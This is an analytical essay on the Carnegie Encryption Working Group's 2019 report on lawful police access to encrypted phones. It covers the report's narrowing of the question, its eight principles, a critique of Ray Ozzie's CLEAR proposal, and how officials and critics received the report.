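# The Carnegie Encryption Working Group's 2019 report as a model for settling divided technology policy disputes

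## The encryption dispute and the group that Carnegie and Princeton convened

In 2018 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and Princeton University convened the Encryption Working Group, a panel of American experts. The group examined a dispute, dating from the early 1990s, over whether technology companies should have to build their products so that police with a court's authorisation can read encrypted data. Its 21 named members published their conclusions in September 2019. *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* endorses no scheme for police access. It proposes limiting the debate, for the time being, to data stored on mobile phones, and sets out principles and scenarios for judging any proposal. The group's method is of some interest beyond encryption because other technology disputes have stalled in a similar way, including the one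 over whether AI developers should publish the trained parameters of their models for anyone to download.

### What encryption does, and who wants a way round it

Encryption turns readable data into a scrambled form that nobody can practically unscramble without the right key. The only general attack on a well-built cipher is to try every possible key, which takes far too long, so an intruder has to steal the key, guess it, find a flaw in the software or catch the data while it is unscrambled. *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, a 2018 National Academies study for US policymakers, plainly explains the two uses of encryption that matter here.

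The first is the locked phone, whose storage opens with a key that combines the owner's passcode with a second key built into the hardware. The phone imposes a delay after each wrong guess and erases the key after a limited number of them, which leaves the data in place but unreadable. Apple made this the default with iOS 9 and Google with Android Marshmallow, though not every maker of Android phones implements it. Engineers call information stored this way "data at rest".

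A message traveling between devices is data in motion. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can decrypt it, not the company that carries it. The Signal protocol, which WhatsApp and several other services use, also gives each message its own short-lived key. Someone who later steals the keys from a phone cannot use them to read earlier messages, which engineers call forward secrecy.

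Police object to encryption that companies cannot unlock because a warrant used to be enough to obtain a suspect's communications. The company that carried or stored them handed over the contents, but a company that holds no key can hand over only scrambled data. James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained in 2014 that his agents had the legal authority to read such material but often lacked the technical ability, a problem that officials call "going dark". Jim Baker was the FBI's chief lawyer during its 2016 fight with Apple and later became a member of the group. In *Rethinking Encryption*, Baker (2019) wrote that when investigators cannot read a suspect's phone, they find it harder to learn what happened and to identify accomplices and victims, and that victims of crime suffer as a result. He also described a legal gap. Courts issue warrants for encrypted data, but no statute clearly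 empowers a court to make a manufacturer redesign its product so that investigators can read the data. Lawful access, which much of the older literature calls "exceptional access", is a technical and legal means of closing that gap.

The fullest statement of the case against lawful access to encrypted communications came from fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, two of whom, Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, later joined the group. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued that such access would require somebody to keep keys that are best deleted straight after use. It would also make systems more complicated, and every added feature can interact with others to create a vulnerability, especially when police use the feature in secret and few people can test it. Anyone who broke into the store of keys would get everything the police could get, and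 the paper cited the recent theft of records from the US government's personnel office as a sign that institutions guard such valuable data poorly. Once American agencies had access, agencies in other countries, such as Britain and China, would ask for it too.

In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device designed for key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the decryption key for police to use under set conditions. The government had given up on escrow by 2000, under pressure from industry and some allies. In 1992 an FBI unit had warned that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible, but Abelson and colleagues noted that this did not happen. The failed forecast is a reason to discount alarm from the police, but not a very strong one, because ordinary people's phones and messages were not encrypted by default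 in 1992, and many were by 2018. The National Academies committee thought both sides were describing real changes, since investigators had access to more relevant data than ever but also encountered more that they could not read.

### The San Bernardino phone

The encryption dispute reached a crisis over one iPhone. On 2 December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The next day the FBI, with a warrant, seized the phone of one of the suspected attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook. It had a numeric passcode, a delay after wrong guesses, and a function that would erase its data after ten failed attempts. On 16 February 2016 federal prosecutors obtained a court order requiring Apple to help the FBI get into the phone.

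Apple publicly refused the same day. According to Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), the FBI wanted a new version of the phone's operating system without several of its protections, so that a computer could enter passcodes at high speed until one worked. The government said it would use the software only on this phone. Apple replied that the software, once written, could open any iPhone in someone's physical possession. It objected equally to the FBI's legal argument, which relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute. Apple feared that a court that accepted this argument could next order it to write surveillance software.

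No court decided who was right. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) reconstructs the dates. An outside vendor came forward with a possible method on 16 March and demonstrated it to FBI leaders on 20 March. Prosecutors told the court about it the next day, before the judge had ruled, and on 28 March they reported that the FBI had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple's help.

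The inquiry also found that the vendor had been working on its method for many months and was almost 90 per cent of the way there in February. The head of the FBI unit that dealt with the vendor began asking around only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before prosecutors went to court. This unit head told the inspectors that his counterpart in the unit responsible for the phone "was definitely not happy" when the case against Apple could not go on. The inspectors found that nobody had given Congress false testimony, and they blamed the delay on poor communication. Still, the FBI had not properly asked its own suppliers before it told a court that it needed Apple's help.

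Both sides could find support in this. Critics of lawful access could point out that the FBI had gotten into the phone without a mandate. Baker, who stood by his work on the case, answered that buying a technique for one phone does not solve the general problem. He had expected the attack to move Congress to legislate, but it did not.

### What the National Academies had already supplied

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had already covered much of the same ground by the time the group met. They had appointed a committee of fourteen, whose terms of reference kept it from answering the main question, whether the law should require access. The committee produced a framework of eight questions to ask about any proposal. These cover how reliably, quickly and widely it would give investigators what they want; how it would affect security; how it would affect privacy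 and human rights; how it would affect commerce and innovation; what it would cost and who would pay; whether it fits existing law; what effects it would have abroad; and whether anyone could oversee it effectively.

The committee also accepted part of each side's argument. It found that any access mechanism weakens security to some degree and that the lack of one hampers investigations to some degree. The data were too poor for it to say how much in either case.

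The eight questions in the National Academies study apply to every proposal, so they do not help people decide which one to discuss first. The group saw a chance to fill that gap. Its members wrote in the 2019 report that they wanted to expand on the study rather than repeat it, by going deeper into one part of the problem and offering a more specific way to evaluate schemes for that part. They wrote for national policymakers in the United States. Landau had served on the National Academies committee, and four other members of the group (Rivest, Ed Felten, Chris Inglis and Susan Hennessey) had reviewed the committee's draft.

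### Who was in the room

The conveners wanted members with different backgrounds. Denis McDonough, a member of the group and President Obama's former chief of staff, described the design in *Toward a More Constructive Encryption Debate* (2019), a note that accompanied the group's first papers. He wrote of bringing together former senior officials, business representatives, privacy and civil rights advocates, law enforcement experts and computer scientists for talks that would combine technical rigour with policy.

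Former senior federal officials formed the largest bloc, with nine of the 21 members listed as having held such posts. Baker had led the FBI's legal effort against Apple, and Sean Joyce had been the bureau's deputy director. Inglis had been deputy director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and Avril Haines had been deputy director of the CIA. The computer scientists included Landau of Tufts University, Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Felten of Princeton. The privacy and civil rights advocates included Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, Laura Moy of Georgetown's law school and Harlan Yu, who ran Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice. Some members had experience in more than one field. Alex Macgillivray, for example, had been general counsel of Twitter before he became a deputy chief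 technology officer in the White House.

The list may not be complete. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's web page for the project, *Encryption Working Group*, lists 20 names and includes a note that some members preferred to stay anonymous for the time being. Lisa Monaco, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, is not among the 20.

The group set out to bridge two camps, but no member was a serving police officer or prosecutor, and none is listed as working for Apple or Google, whose products any scheme for phones would have to change. The National Academies committee had done better on both counts, with an investigator from the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation and employees of Google, Microsoft and Intel. Federal agencies sent observers to some of the Carnegie group's sessions, but the observers did not sign the report. The members acknowledged that the encryption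 debate often leaves out communities of colour and low-income communities, and that several such communities had no representation in their own group either. They wrote that anyone who built on the work should widen the representation.

People who have left office can agree to things that their old employers would not. Baker is the clearest example. He had fought the FBI's case in 2016, but in late 2019, six weeks after the report came out, he published his essay urging the government, including law enforcement, to embrace encryption as a defence against foreign hackers. According to *Breaking the Encryption Impasse* (McDonough and Landau, 2020), the Justice Department and the FBI wanted end-to-end encryption banned, and nobody then working for either belonged to the group. The group's agreement was therefore weaker evidence that the institutions could agree than its roster suggests.

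### Rules for arguing, and two straw men

The group offered thirteen guidelines for a better debate. The four most important are to avoid absolutist positions, accept imperfection, separate the debate into its parts, and produce better data.

Accepting imperfection meant a concession from each camp. Security advocates would have to consider some increase in risk rather than dismiss it out of hand, and police would have to accept that they may never get all the data they seek. These concessions are a little less equal than they appear, because police would be accepting more or less the situation they already have, while security engineers would be agreeing to consider adding a new weakness to a product.

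The group separated the debate into parts because stored phone data, messages in transit and files on a company's servers involve different technologies, companies and laws, so one answer for all of them is likely to fail. This approach led it to focus on phones.

The call for better data followed an embarrassing error by the FBI. For seven months the bureau had said that it could not open 7,775 phones in a single year. The true figure was between 1,000 and 2,000, and the bureau blamed programming errors, as Fortune (2018) reported. The group asked agencies to count the locked devices they encounter and record the kind of crime involved. It also wanted to know what other sources of the same evidence existed, and it asked for evidence of the harms of giving investigators access, such as how much privacy people who are not suspects would lose.

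The rule against absolutism was the first one the group wrote down and the first it applied. McDonough and Landau recall that members began their opening meeting by rejecting two "straw men". These were that everyone should stop looking for ways to give access to encrypted information, and that police cannot protect the public unless they can access all encrypted data. In the report, the members called these positions caricatures that no serious participant holds.

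According to Duo's *Working Group Attempts Consensus on Encryption, Lawful Access*, Rob Graham of the security firm Errata Security disliked the term "absolutist," which he saw as a code word for people who oppose backdoors. He thought it better described the police, because they claim a right to everything. He suggested that the police drop that claim and accept that they can protect the public without decrypting every phone.

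Graham's complaint mostly misreads the report. The second straw man is the claim he wanted police to give up, and the members spent a paragraph answering it, writing that some information has always been beyond the reach of the police and society has continued to function. His complaint has more force against the assurance that nobody serious holds such views. After the *Charlie Hebdo* murders in Paris, David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, said that the country must not allow a means of communication that the state could not read with a warrant. His position, like the ban that the Justice Department wanted, stops short of the caricature, but both are demands for access without exceptions from people with the power to press them. The opposite extreme is harder to find in pure form. Even Abelson and colleagues asked officials to propose concrete technical requirements that experts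 could test, and wanted legislators to reject mandates that lacked them. The group itself came close to the first straw man on messages, because it advised against pursuing access to data in motion for now.

After setting aside the extreme positions, the members agreed on what is possible but disagreed about what the law should require. They agreed that developers can build systems that let an authorised third party in, and some companies already use disk encryption that lets their own technical staff recover an employee's files. But the members recorded "significant disagreement" over whether the law should require such access. They also agreed that police can work in a world with more encryption, but recorded "significant disagreement" over whether police should simply have to cope with every kind of encryption product. They agreed on the minimum conditions that a proposal for phones should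 meet, but not that any existing proposal met them.

Members of the group described the result similarly. R Street's *New Perspectives on the Future of Encryption* carries a May 2019 article in which Baker and Landau wrote that the group had found no "silver bullet". In October, Baker wrote that it had found no clear solution acceptable to everyone. Macgillivray wrote on Twitter, in remarks quoted by Duo, that the members had pushed hard for consensus but had reached none on any method of access they thought worthwhile. He doubted that anyone would ever find one, though he acknowledged that some of his colleagues might think one was near. Every member had approved the common text, and each probably held opinions that went well beyond it.

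## How the report narrowed the question and proposed to test answers

The members could agree on minimum conditions for phones because they had first excluded nearly everything else from the discussion. The 2019 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace presents these exclusions as a decision tree with six branches. At each branch, the group kept one part of the encryption dispute and set another aside. This left one kind of scheme, in which a copy of a phone's decryption key stays on the phone and police can recover it only if they physically have the phone.

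The members illustrated the scheme with a hypothetical case. The FBI arrests a woman on suspicion of laundering money. Some of her notes exist only on her phone, she refuses to give the passcode, and the phone will erase its contents if agents try to guess it. Under the scheme, the agents get a warrant, extract a key that works only on that phone, and read the notes.

### The six branches

The group began by leaving out foreign intelligence. Spy agencies run into encryption abroad, but the members thought it reasonable to assume that it is probably less of a problem for them than for the police, who have to work within the criminal justice system and have fewer other options.

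At the second branch, the group kept data at rest and dropped data in motion. This was the most serious omission, since police often name messaging services such as WhatsApp as a major obstacle. The group dropped data in motion because of forward secrecy, the protection that comes from giving each message its own short-lived key. For the police to read old messages, somebody would have to store these keys after use or link them to another stored key. Anyone who broke into the store could then read old messages, so criminals and foreign spies would have a very good reason to try. Better engineering does not obviously help, because access to past messages depends on keeping keys that forward secrecy requires people not to keep. The members found no reasonably promising approach and advised against policy changes to give access to data in motion, at least for now.

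Some cryptographers have since worked on the problem the group set aside. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer cited the group's finding and explained why phones are easier. Tamper-resistant hardware and the need to hold the device can limit mass surveillance of phones, but similar limits seem hard to build for messages. They designed a system in which police cannot use a warrant without leaving a public record. It works fairly naturally for messages sent after the warrant takes effect. But investigators often want messages sent before a crime, and the three proved that any such system for those messages would imply a very powerful kind of encryption, which opens only for someone who can prove that a stated condition holds. They took this as a sign of how hard the problem is.

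The third branch kept phones and dropped laptops, desktop computers and cloud storage, mainly because police most often ask for access to phones. Laptop owners can change almost any of the software on their machines, which makes an access scheme easier to get round, and laptops vary so much that a scheme might interfere with their normal working. Police are less concerned about cloud storage because providers often keep the keys so that customers who forget a password can recover their files, and a provider with a key can comply with a warrant. The members also argued that a phone mandate would be easier to administer, because a fairly small number of regulated companies run the national cellular networks. That argument is weaker, as they partly acknowledged in a note, because some phones already used only Wi-Fi and a mandate for cellular devices could lead to more of them.

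The members disagreed at the fourth branch. They saw two main ways into a phone: key escrow, and a special software update that the company sends to that phone to let police read its data. They mentioned police hacking as an alternative but left it outside the paper's scope. The group chose escrow, largely to protect ordinary updates, which repair known flaws. People who suspected that updates might come from the police could stop installing them, and minority groups who fear police attention might refuse more often than others. Engineers were also developing ways for users to confirm that they had received the standard update, which would expose a secret one. And a suspect who knows about the investigation is unlikely to accept any update.

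Supporters of the update method replied that it could be narrow and targeted if companies and courts handled it carefully. They said that nobody had evidence that users would react so badly, and they doubted that the checking technology would spread. They also pointed out that a company could update a phone after the police had seized it. The San Bernardino case supports this last point, since the FBI had the phone and wanted Apple to write software for it. The group agreed to set aside the update method, even though it was at issue in this best-known case, because too much about updates was unknown or in dispute.

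The last two branches concern where to keep the escrowed key and how police should reach it. A central store of keys for many phones would attract thieves, and a single break-in could expose every user, so the group preferred on-device escrow, which keeps each copy on its own phone. It also required police to have physical possession of the phone. If keys could be fetched over a network, an attacker could automate the work and collect as many as a central store would have held, so on-device escrow would achieve little.

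Together, these two choices prevent attackers from opening many phones at once. An attacker may manage to open a phone, but only after getting hold of it. The members considered this narrower question the easiest part of the dispute, and wrote that if good-faith debate failed here, it would probably fail everywhere else.

The working group added that the copy on the phone could stay unreadable until police gathered further keys through a separate process. It did not say who should hold those keys, and much of the argument over actual designs is about that.

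### Eight principles and nine scenarios

The members next set out what a scheme for phones should satisfy. They started from the principles that Savage (2018), in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk*, had proposed alongside his own design, and judged them a good but incomplete start. They took over his requirement of legal authorisation, modified two others, and added more, including one on equity. The final list has eight:

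- Law enforcement utility: the scheme meaningfully and predictably addresses a problem that police have shown to exist.
- Equity: it has meaningful safeguards against worsening existing disparities in policing, for example by race, class, religion or gender.
- Specificity: the means of opening one phone is useful only for that phone, and nobody can practically turn it to mass surveillance, even after compromising part of the system.
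- Focus: it does not appreciably reduce security for the public at large, only for people who are subject to legitimate police access.
- Authorisation: police can use it only through proper legal process, such as a warrant.
- Limitation: the legal standard for using it restricts its scope, for example by the severity of the crime.
- Auditability: each use leaves a record that overseers can check, and the phone's owner eventually learns of it.
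- Transparency, evaluation and oversight: officials document and publish their use of it in enough detail for policymakers and the public to hold them to account.

Specificity and focus test whether a proposal has the property behind the last two branches. Limitation depends mostly on legislators, and no phone maker could satisfy it alone. The group meant the list to apply to bills as well as to technical designs.

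The working group wrote nine use cases, short scenarios with questions attached, to find out where a scheme might fail. In each, the members asked whether someone could compromise the individual phone and how many phones that person could compromise. They wanted the answers compared with the status quo, so a danger that phones already face counts against a scheme only if the scheme makes it worse.

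Three of the scenarios involve someone who wants to read another person's phone without proper authority: a foreign border or intelligence service that confiscates a traveller's phone at an airport, someone in a marriage dispute, and a repressive government that ignores legal process. Three more involve attacks on the system behind the phones by skilled remote hackers, a hostile government that plants compromised parts or software, or an insider at the manufacturer, the service provider or the police. In these three, the number of phones affected matters most.

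The remaining scenarios concern side effects and usefulness. A suspect facing arrest might disable the access mechanism, and if enough suspects could do this, the police would gain little. Local police forces, as well as the FBI, might get the mechanism, which raises questions about their technical skill and about racial inequities. American manufacturers might lose business or face contradictory laws in different countries. The two standard questions suit these scenarios poorly, since a lost sale, for example, doesn't compromise a phone, and the members attached other questions to them.

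### Testing Ray Ozzie's CLEAR

The group did not publish a full test of any scheme. CLEAR, one of the two phone designs it cited, is a good candidate for such a test because its critics had already examined it in some detail. Ray Ozzie, Microsoft's former chief software architect, designed CLEAR.

*Providing Low Risk Exceptional Access* (Ozzie, 2017), a patent application, described who would hold which key. The phone has a key that opens its storage. The manufacturer has a matching public and private key, and only the private key can decrypt what the public key encrypts. The phone uses the public key to encrypt a copy of its storage key and keeps the result where a locked phone can still display it. The manufacturer keeps the private key in specially hardened equipment. The police hold no key. Once they have the phone and a court order, they send the encrypted copy to the manufacturer, which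 checks the request, decrypts the copy and returns a key for that phone. In the version Ozzie presented in 2018, the phone then freezes its contents and never works normally again.

CLEAR for phones passes all six branches. It gives access to police who have court orders, does not rely on software updates, keeps the copy on the phone and requires physical possession of it. Ozzie maintained that CLEAR did not need key escrow, but it fits the group's definition of escrow, and Green (2018) called it a straightforward example in *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie’s “Clear” Proposal*.

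The patent application also covers messages and calls, which the second branch would exclude. The phone would make a table of keys for these, each valid for a period such as a week. It would use the current key to encrypt the secret that protects each conversation, and send the encrypted secret with a copy of the table that only the manufacturer could decrypt. Ozzie argued that the weekly keys would limit police to the dates their authority covered. But anyone who recorded the traffic and later stole the manufacturer's private key could read the old conversations, which forward secrecy prevents.

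Specificity is harder for CLEAR to satisfy. The key that the police receive opens only one phone, but the manufacturer's private key can decrypt the copies on a huge number of phones, and the members gave the absence of a master key as their example of specificity. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, warned that a theft of the manufacturer's keys would leave all of its phones vulnerable. Green wrote that the thieves would gain access to every device in the world. That seems too strong, because they would still need the encrypted copy from each phone. Ozzie also described a variant in which the phone first encrypts its storage key with a secret unique to that device, so the manufacturer's key would remove only the outer layer of encryption. A theft would probably not allow mass surveillance over the internet, but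 a government with the stolen key could open phones one at a time at its airports.

The insider scenario involves the same private key. Ozzie argued that manufacturers already guard equally valuable private keys, which they use to sign software updates. Bellovin, in *An Evaluation of the Ozzie Proposal*, answered that companies use signing keys a few times a year, on a schedule, but would use unlocking keys many times a day. Precautions that people can manage for a rare event are harder to maintain every day. Green added that a company can revoke a signing key when it learns of a theft, but it may never learn that someone has taken an unlocking key. Ozzie suggested replacing the keys periodically, but Green doubted that this would be enough.

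There could be dishonest insiders among the police too, and impostors. "Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal" (2018), an opinion piece in *Ars Technica*, put the number of American police agencies that the system would have to authenticate at 15,000. An insider could help open a single phone with a false request, or could copy the private key and help open as many phones as accomplices could collect. The strongest objection to CLEAR is that the key must come out of storage often, because a scheme that is useful to police has to answer a great many requests, and better cryptography would not change that.

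CLEAR does better in the border scenario, at least against secret searches, because travellers will notice that their phones no longer work. Ozzie claimed that this would block covert use at borders. Bellovin and colleagues agreed that it would tend to discourage it, but they could not tell whether an agency might restore the data to a replacement phone and hand that back. It would do less to stop a government that did not care whether the traveller noticed. Bellovin and colleagues were almost certain that most other developed countries would insist on similar access, and they expected many to demand unlocking centres on their own territory. Each additional centre would be another place where keys could be stolen.

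The safeguard also depends on a chip that reliably disables the phone. Green compared it with the security processor that Apple began putting in its phones in 2013 to limit passcode guesses. Two companies, Cellebrite and Grayshift, had since found ways around it, and Green put the cost to police at $3,000 to $5,000 a phone. Their success casts doubt on whether Ozzie's chip would be reliable. But it also changes the comparison with the status quo, because police could already pay to open phones one at a time.

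CLEAR had another flaw, which its first expert reviewers had missed. *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol* (Tromer, 2018) showed that a criminal could open a targeted phone, but would have to repeat the effort for each one and so could not easily open many phones.

Bellovin and four colleagues, including Landau and Rivest of the Encryption Working Group, raised further objections that match the group's other scenarios. A suspect could defeat CLEAR by installing an app that adds its own layer of encryption. Every maker of a new phone would have to staff an unlocking service, which would be a particular burden for open-source developers. The police would probably have to pay several hundred dollars for each phone they ruined. The critics applied the National Academies' framework to CLEAR and found that they could not answer most of its questions. They called CLEAR "a sketch of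 an idea" and thought it would be foolish to legislate on that basis.

Savage tried to avoid the master key. In his design, the phone stores a copy of the owner's passcode in a component that the phone can write to but not read. To retrieve the passcode, police need the manufacturer's authorisation for that particular device and must keep the phone for an extended period. *Seldom* (2024), a paper on anonymous communication that reviews earlier access schemes, gives this period as hours to days. A border officer could hardly hold a phone that long in secret, and a dishonest employee could not open phones remotely.

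Savage's design therefore fits specificity better than CLEAR does, as might be expected, since the group adapted that principle partly from his. But the design depends on the component resisting attackers who have the phone, and the record of Apple's processor is not encouraging. It also depends on the manufacturer protecting whatever it uses to authorise each request. The delay protects travellers much better than it protects detainees, because a repressive government can keep a prisoner's phone for as long as it likes.

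### Criteria without a pass mark

CLEAR does fairly well on auditability, because it leaves the owner with a phone that no longer works, but badly on specificity. The group gave no way to decide whether the first makes up for the second. It listed the principles in no particular order and assigned them no weights. It did write that proposals should adhere to all eight "at a minimum", which suggests that a single failure is enough to reject a scheme. But that rule needs thresholds, and the principles don't include any. Because the group didn't define how large a loss of security is "appreciable", a cryptographer and a former FBI official could both endorse the principle of focus and still disagree about every design.

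The scenarios also require information that nobody can readily supply, such as the probability that sophisticated hackers would succeed. Estimating that probability would take a far more complete design than CLEAR, and a company has little reason to pay for one without knowing what would count as good enough.

Some objections to lawful access would apply even to a technically perfect design. In *Security Is Not Enough*, Monteiro (2026) noted that cryptographers are still working on ways to give governments access without weakening everyone's security, and argued that people who understand privacy only as security have little to say about such work. The group's list partly addresses this concern, since equity and limitation would apply however secure the scheme was, but its two standard questions do not because they concern only compromised phones.

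The members did not conclude that any existing proposal for phones was viable, that any future one would be, or that the law should change.

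## How the report was received and what governments did next

The Encryption Working Group deliberately avoided endorsing anything, but early readers disagreed about what it supported. Some praised it for ruling out key escrow, while others thought it had proposed key escrow and attacked it for that. Officials mostly kept asking for access to messages as well as phones. One prosecutor cited the report to Congress in support of a law that the group's members had not recommended.

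### What the first readers made of it

In *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier agreed that policymakers should treat stored data and messages separately, but he did not believe that police access to stored data offered an acceptable balance of risk and benefit either. A day later, on 12 September 2019, he wrote more warmly that the report moved the debate forward and that its points were big steps given who had signed it, above all Baker and Inglis. He summarised part of its advice as "no key escrow".

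That is true of messages but not of phones. The passage he quoted concerns only the keys to messages, and for phones the group chose escrow as the approach to study. Duo repeated the phrase in its news story and described key escrow as a master key that could decrypt everything, a kind of escrow that the principle of specificity forbids.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the opposite mistake. It called the report "deeply misguided" and said that the report endorsed a version of key escrow. The members had written that they endorsed no technical approach, and in a note they left open the options of prohibiting access or leaving things as they were. EFF's mistake is easy to understand, because the report takes six steps to reach one kind of scheme and illustrates it with a money launderer's phone, which makes it look like a proposal despite its disclaimers.

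Most of EFF's objections still hold after the correction. EFF did not object to breaking the debate into parts, but thought that doing so in this case only limited the area of damage. Like Abelson and colleagues, it warned of stolen keys and of foreign governments demanding the same access. The group had worried about people distrusting software updates, and EFF replied that a phone with a built-in key for the police would have the same problem. The parallel is imperfect, because someone who refuses updates leaves known flaws unrepaired, while someone who distrusts an escrowed key has no equally easy way to make their own phone less safe.

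Mike Masnick was friendlier to the report in Techdirt's *Encryption Working Group Releases Paper To 'Move The Conversation Forward'*. He complained that one camp usually talks only about the benefits of access and the other only about the drawbacks, and he thought weighing both against a set of scenarios was the right approach. He was extremely sceptical that any scheme would pass such a test. He also doubted that the people demanding access wanted a conversation at all, and expected that Attorney General William Barr, FBI Director Christopher Wray, Senator Richard Burr or Manhattan District Attorney Cyrus Vance would soon be talking about "going dark" again and ignoring the framework.

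On his website, Jon Camfield called the report "dangerously US-centric" and complained that its scenarios leave out authoritarian states and the activists they would target. The ninth scenario, however, concerns a repressive government and includes a question about what could happen to a human rights activist. Camfield was right about the general slant, since the group's members said they were writing for American policymakers. But they also warned that American policy would lend legitimacy to imitations in countries with weaker courts.

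Camfield had a better argument that does not depend on the scenarios. He wrote that even if a country's institutions deserve such a power today, nobody can guarantee that they will deserve it later. The group's two standard questions do not capture this danger well, because a system's rightful operator can change for the worse without anyone breaking in.

Waldron and Lesmes later misread the report in *Reframing the Crypto Wars*, a 2021 paper from R Street, the think tank where Baker had directed work on cybersecurity. They praised the group for narrowing the focus to "data sitting in databases". Databases mostly sit on companies' servers, and the group had set cloud storage aside to concentrate on phones. Even sympathetic specialists, then, noted the split between data at rest and data in motion but missed the rest of the narrowing. The omission matters because the last two branches, on-device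 escrow and physical possession, are the ones meant to prevent mass surveillance.

### Testing the prediction

Checking Masnick's prediction takes care because people had distinguished stored data from messages long before 2019, so an official who did so afterwards did not necessarily get the distinction from the group. An official who changed position after September 2019 and cited the report as a reason would be better evidence of its influence. So would a bill that required the report's more distinctive features, such as a key that never leaves the phone, or an agency's published assessment of a scheme against the eight principles.

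The first official statement came 24 days after the report, in *Open letter from the Home Secretary* (Barr, McAleenan and Dutton, 2019). Barr wrote to Facebook with Priti Patel, the British home secretary; Kevin McAleenan, the acting US secretary of homeland security; and Peter Dutton, Australia's home affairs minister. They asked Facebook not to extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging services unless it could keep users as safe as before and give police lawful access to the content of messages. The group had just advised governments not to pursue this kind of access. Barr had not changed his position. Duo reported that he had already called that summer for a law to make apps such as WhatsApp hand over decrypted messages.

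Much of the letter concerned the detection of child abuse material in users' messages, which the group's report had hardly touched. Facebook made 16.8 million reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2018, many of them after its own systems had found such material. The centre estimated that 70 per cent of Facebook's reporting would disappear under the new plan. Access to seized phones would do little to make up for that loss, because police need a suspect before they can seize a phone, and they often find suspects through these reports. The group had chosen to address the easiest part of the dispute, which left out the issue that officials were about to press hardest.

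### The hearing and the prosecutor

The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on encryption on 10 December 2019, with witnesses from Apple, Facebook and the Manhattan district attorney's office. Hackett (2019) reported in *What Senators Ignore When They Threaten Encryption* that members of the committee threatened to require workarounds by law. Dianne Feinstein (2019), the senior Democrat, was gentler in her written statement, asking the witnesses to identify ways to comply with legal process without creating unacceptable vulnerabilities.

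Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford lawyer who opposes access mandates, wrote in *Thoughts on the Senate Judiciary Committee's Hearing on Encryption* (2019) that senators talked mostly about phones and had little interest in messages. She also reported that Vance offered to give up on end-to-end encrypted messages and settle for a law on devices. On its face, the hearing followed the group's separation of phones from messages, three months after the report was published.

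In his written testimony, *Smartphone Encryption and Public Safety*, Vance (2019) proposed a "middle ground" that would require a warrant and cover only data at rest, such as the photos and messages already on a phone. He told the senators that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, this was the position "most likely to enable fruitful debate among diverse communities-of-interest". In the Carnegie report, those words describe an area for discussion, but Vance applied them to a position and asked for federal legislation to put it into effect. He left out the members' caveat that they had not concluded that the law should change.

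Vance had held the position attributed to the Carnegie report for four years before it was published, so the report gave him a respectable endorsement of something he already wanted. In its first report on smartphone encryption, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2015) had asked Congress to make phones and tablets accessible under a search warrant. That proposal covered only data at rest, and the office took no view on data in transit. If anything, Vance had moved away from the Carnegie position by 2019, when his testimony also attacked Facebook's plan to encrypt its messages.

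Vance cited the report but did not apply its framework. He named no design and did not say where the key should be kept. He told the senators that he was no technologist but was confident that the companies could solve the problem by redesigning their products. Masnick's prediction about the framework was therefore correct in Vance's case.

Vance made one argument that deserved an answer. Until 2014 Apple regularly extracted data from locked phones for the police, and its general counsel told Congress in 2016 that, to the company's knowledge, nobody had ever compromised the process. That record is some evidence against the claim that such a capability is bound to leak. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the law required the capability on every new phone, because that would attract more determined thieves.

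Pfefferkorn thought the concession on messages was a bargaining tactic, in which a negotiator asks for more than he wants so that what he wants looks like a reasonable compromise. She argued that the police could come back for messages once Congress had passed a law on phones, and that Vance could not speak for Barr anyway. As precedent she cited the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, the 1990s statute that requires telephone companies to make calls wiretappable. It exempted "information services", which she took to include Apple and Facebook, and law enforcement had been trying to undo its compromises ever since.

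This is a serious objection to separating a dispute into parts, because whoever wins the first part keeps it and may reopen the others. The group offered no protection against that, and its advice on messages applied only "at least for now". But the precedent also weakens Pfefferkorn's argument a little, because by her own account attempts to extend the statute to companies like Apple had failed so far, so the exemption had lasted about a quarter of a century.

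### Pensacola and the 2020 bill

In December 2019 a Saudi officer shot several people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, and the Justice Department pressed Apple to provide the data from his two iPhones. McDonough and Landau responded in January 2020 by again arguing for a focus on data at rest. The case fit the group's narrow question unusually well because investigators already had the phones. Even so, the argument went much as it had after San Bernardino and ended similarly in May 2020, when the FBI announced that it had got into the phones without Apple's help.

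A month later, on 23 June 2020, Lindsey Graham, who had chaired the December hearing, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act* (2020) with Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn. The bill dropped the separation between data at rest and data in motion. According to Inside Privacy's *Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act Introduced*, it covered both, in criminal and national security cases. PortSwigger's *Proposed LAED Act marks another chapter in the ongoing encryption battle* explained that it would have applied to makers that had sold a million devices in the United States since 2016 and to services with a million users, which could include cloud storage and email.

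The sponsors presented the bill as moderate, stressing in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham, Cotton, Blackburn Introduce Balanced Solution to Bolster National Security* that companies would have to help only after a court had issued a warrant. That condition meets the group's principle of authorisation, which had never been much disputed. EFF objected that the Justice Department could require companies to build in the ability to decrypt data on request, and could do so in connection with a wide range of surveillance orders.

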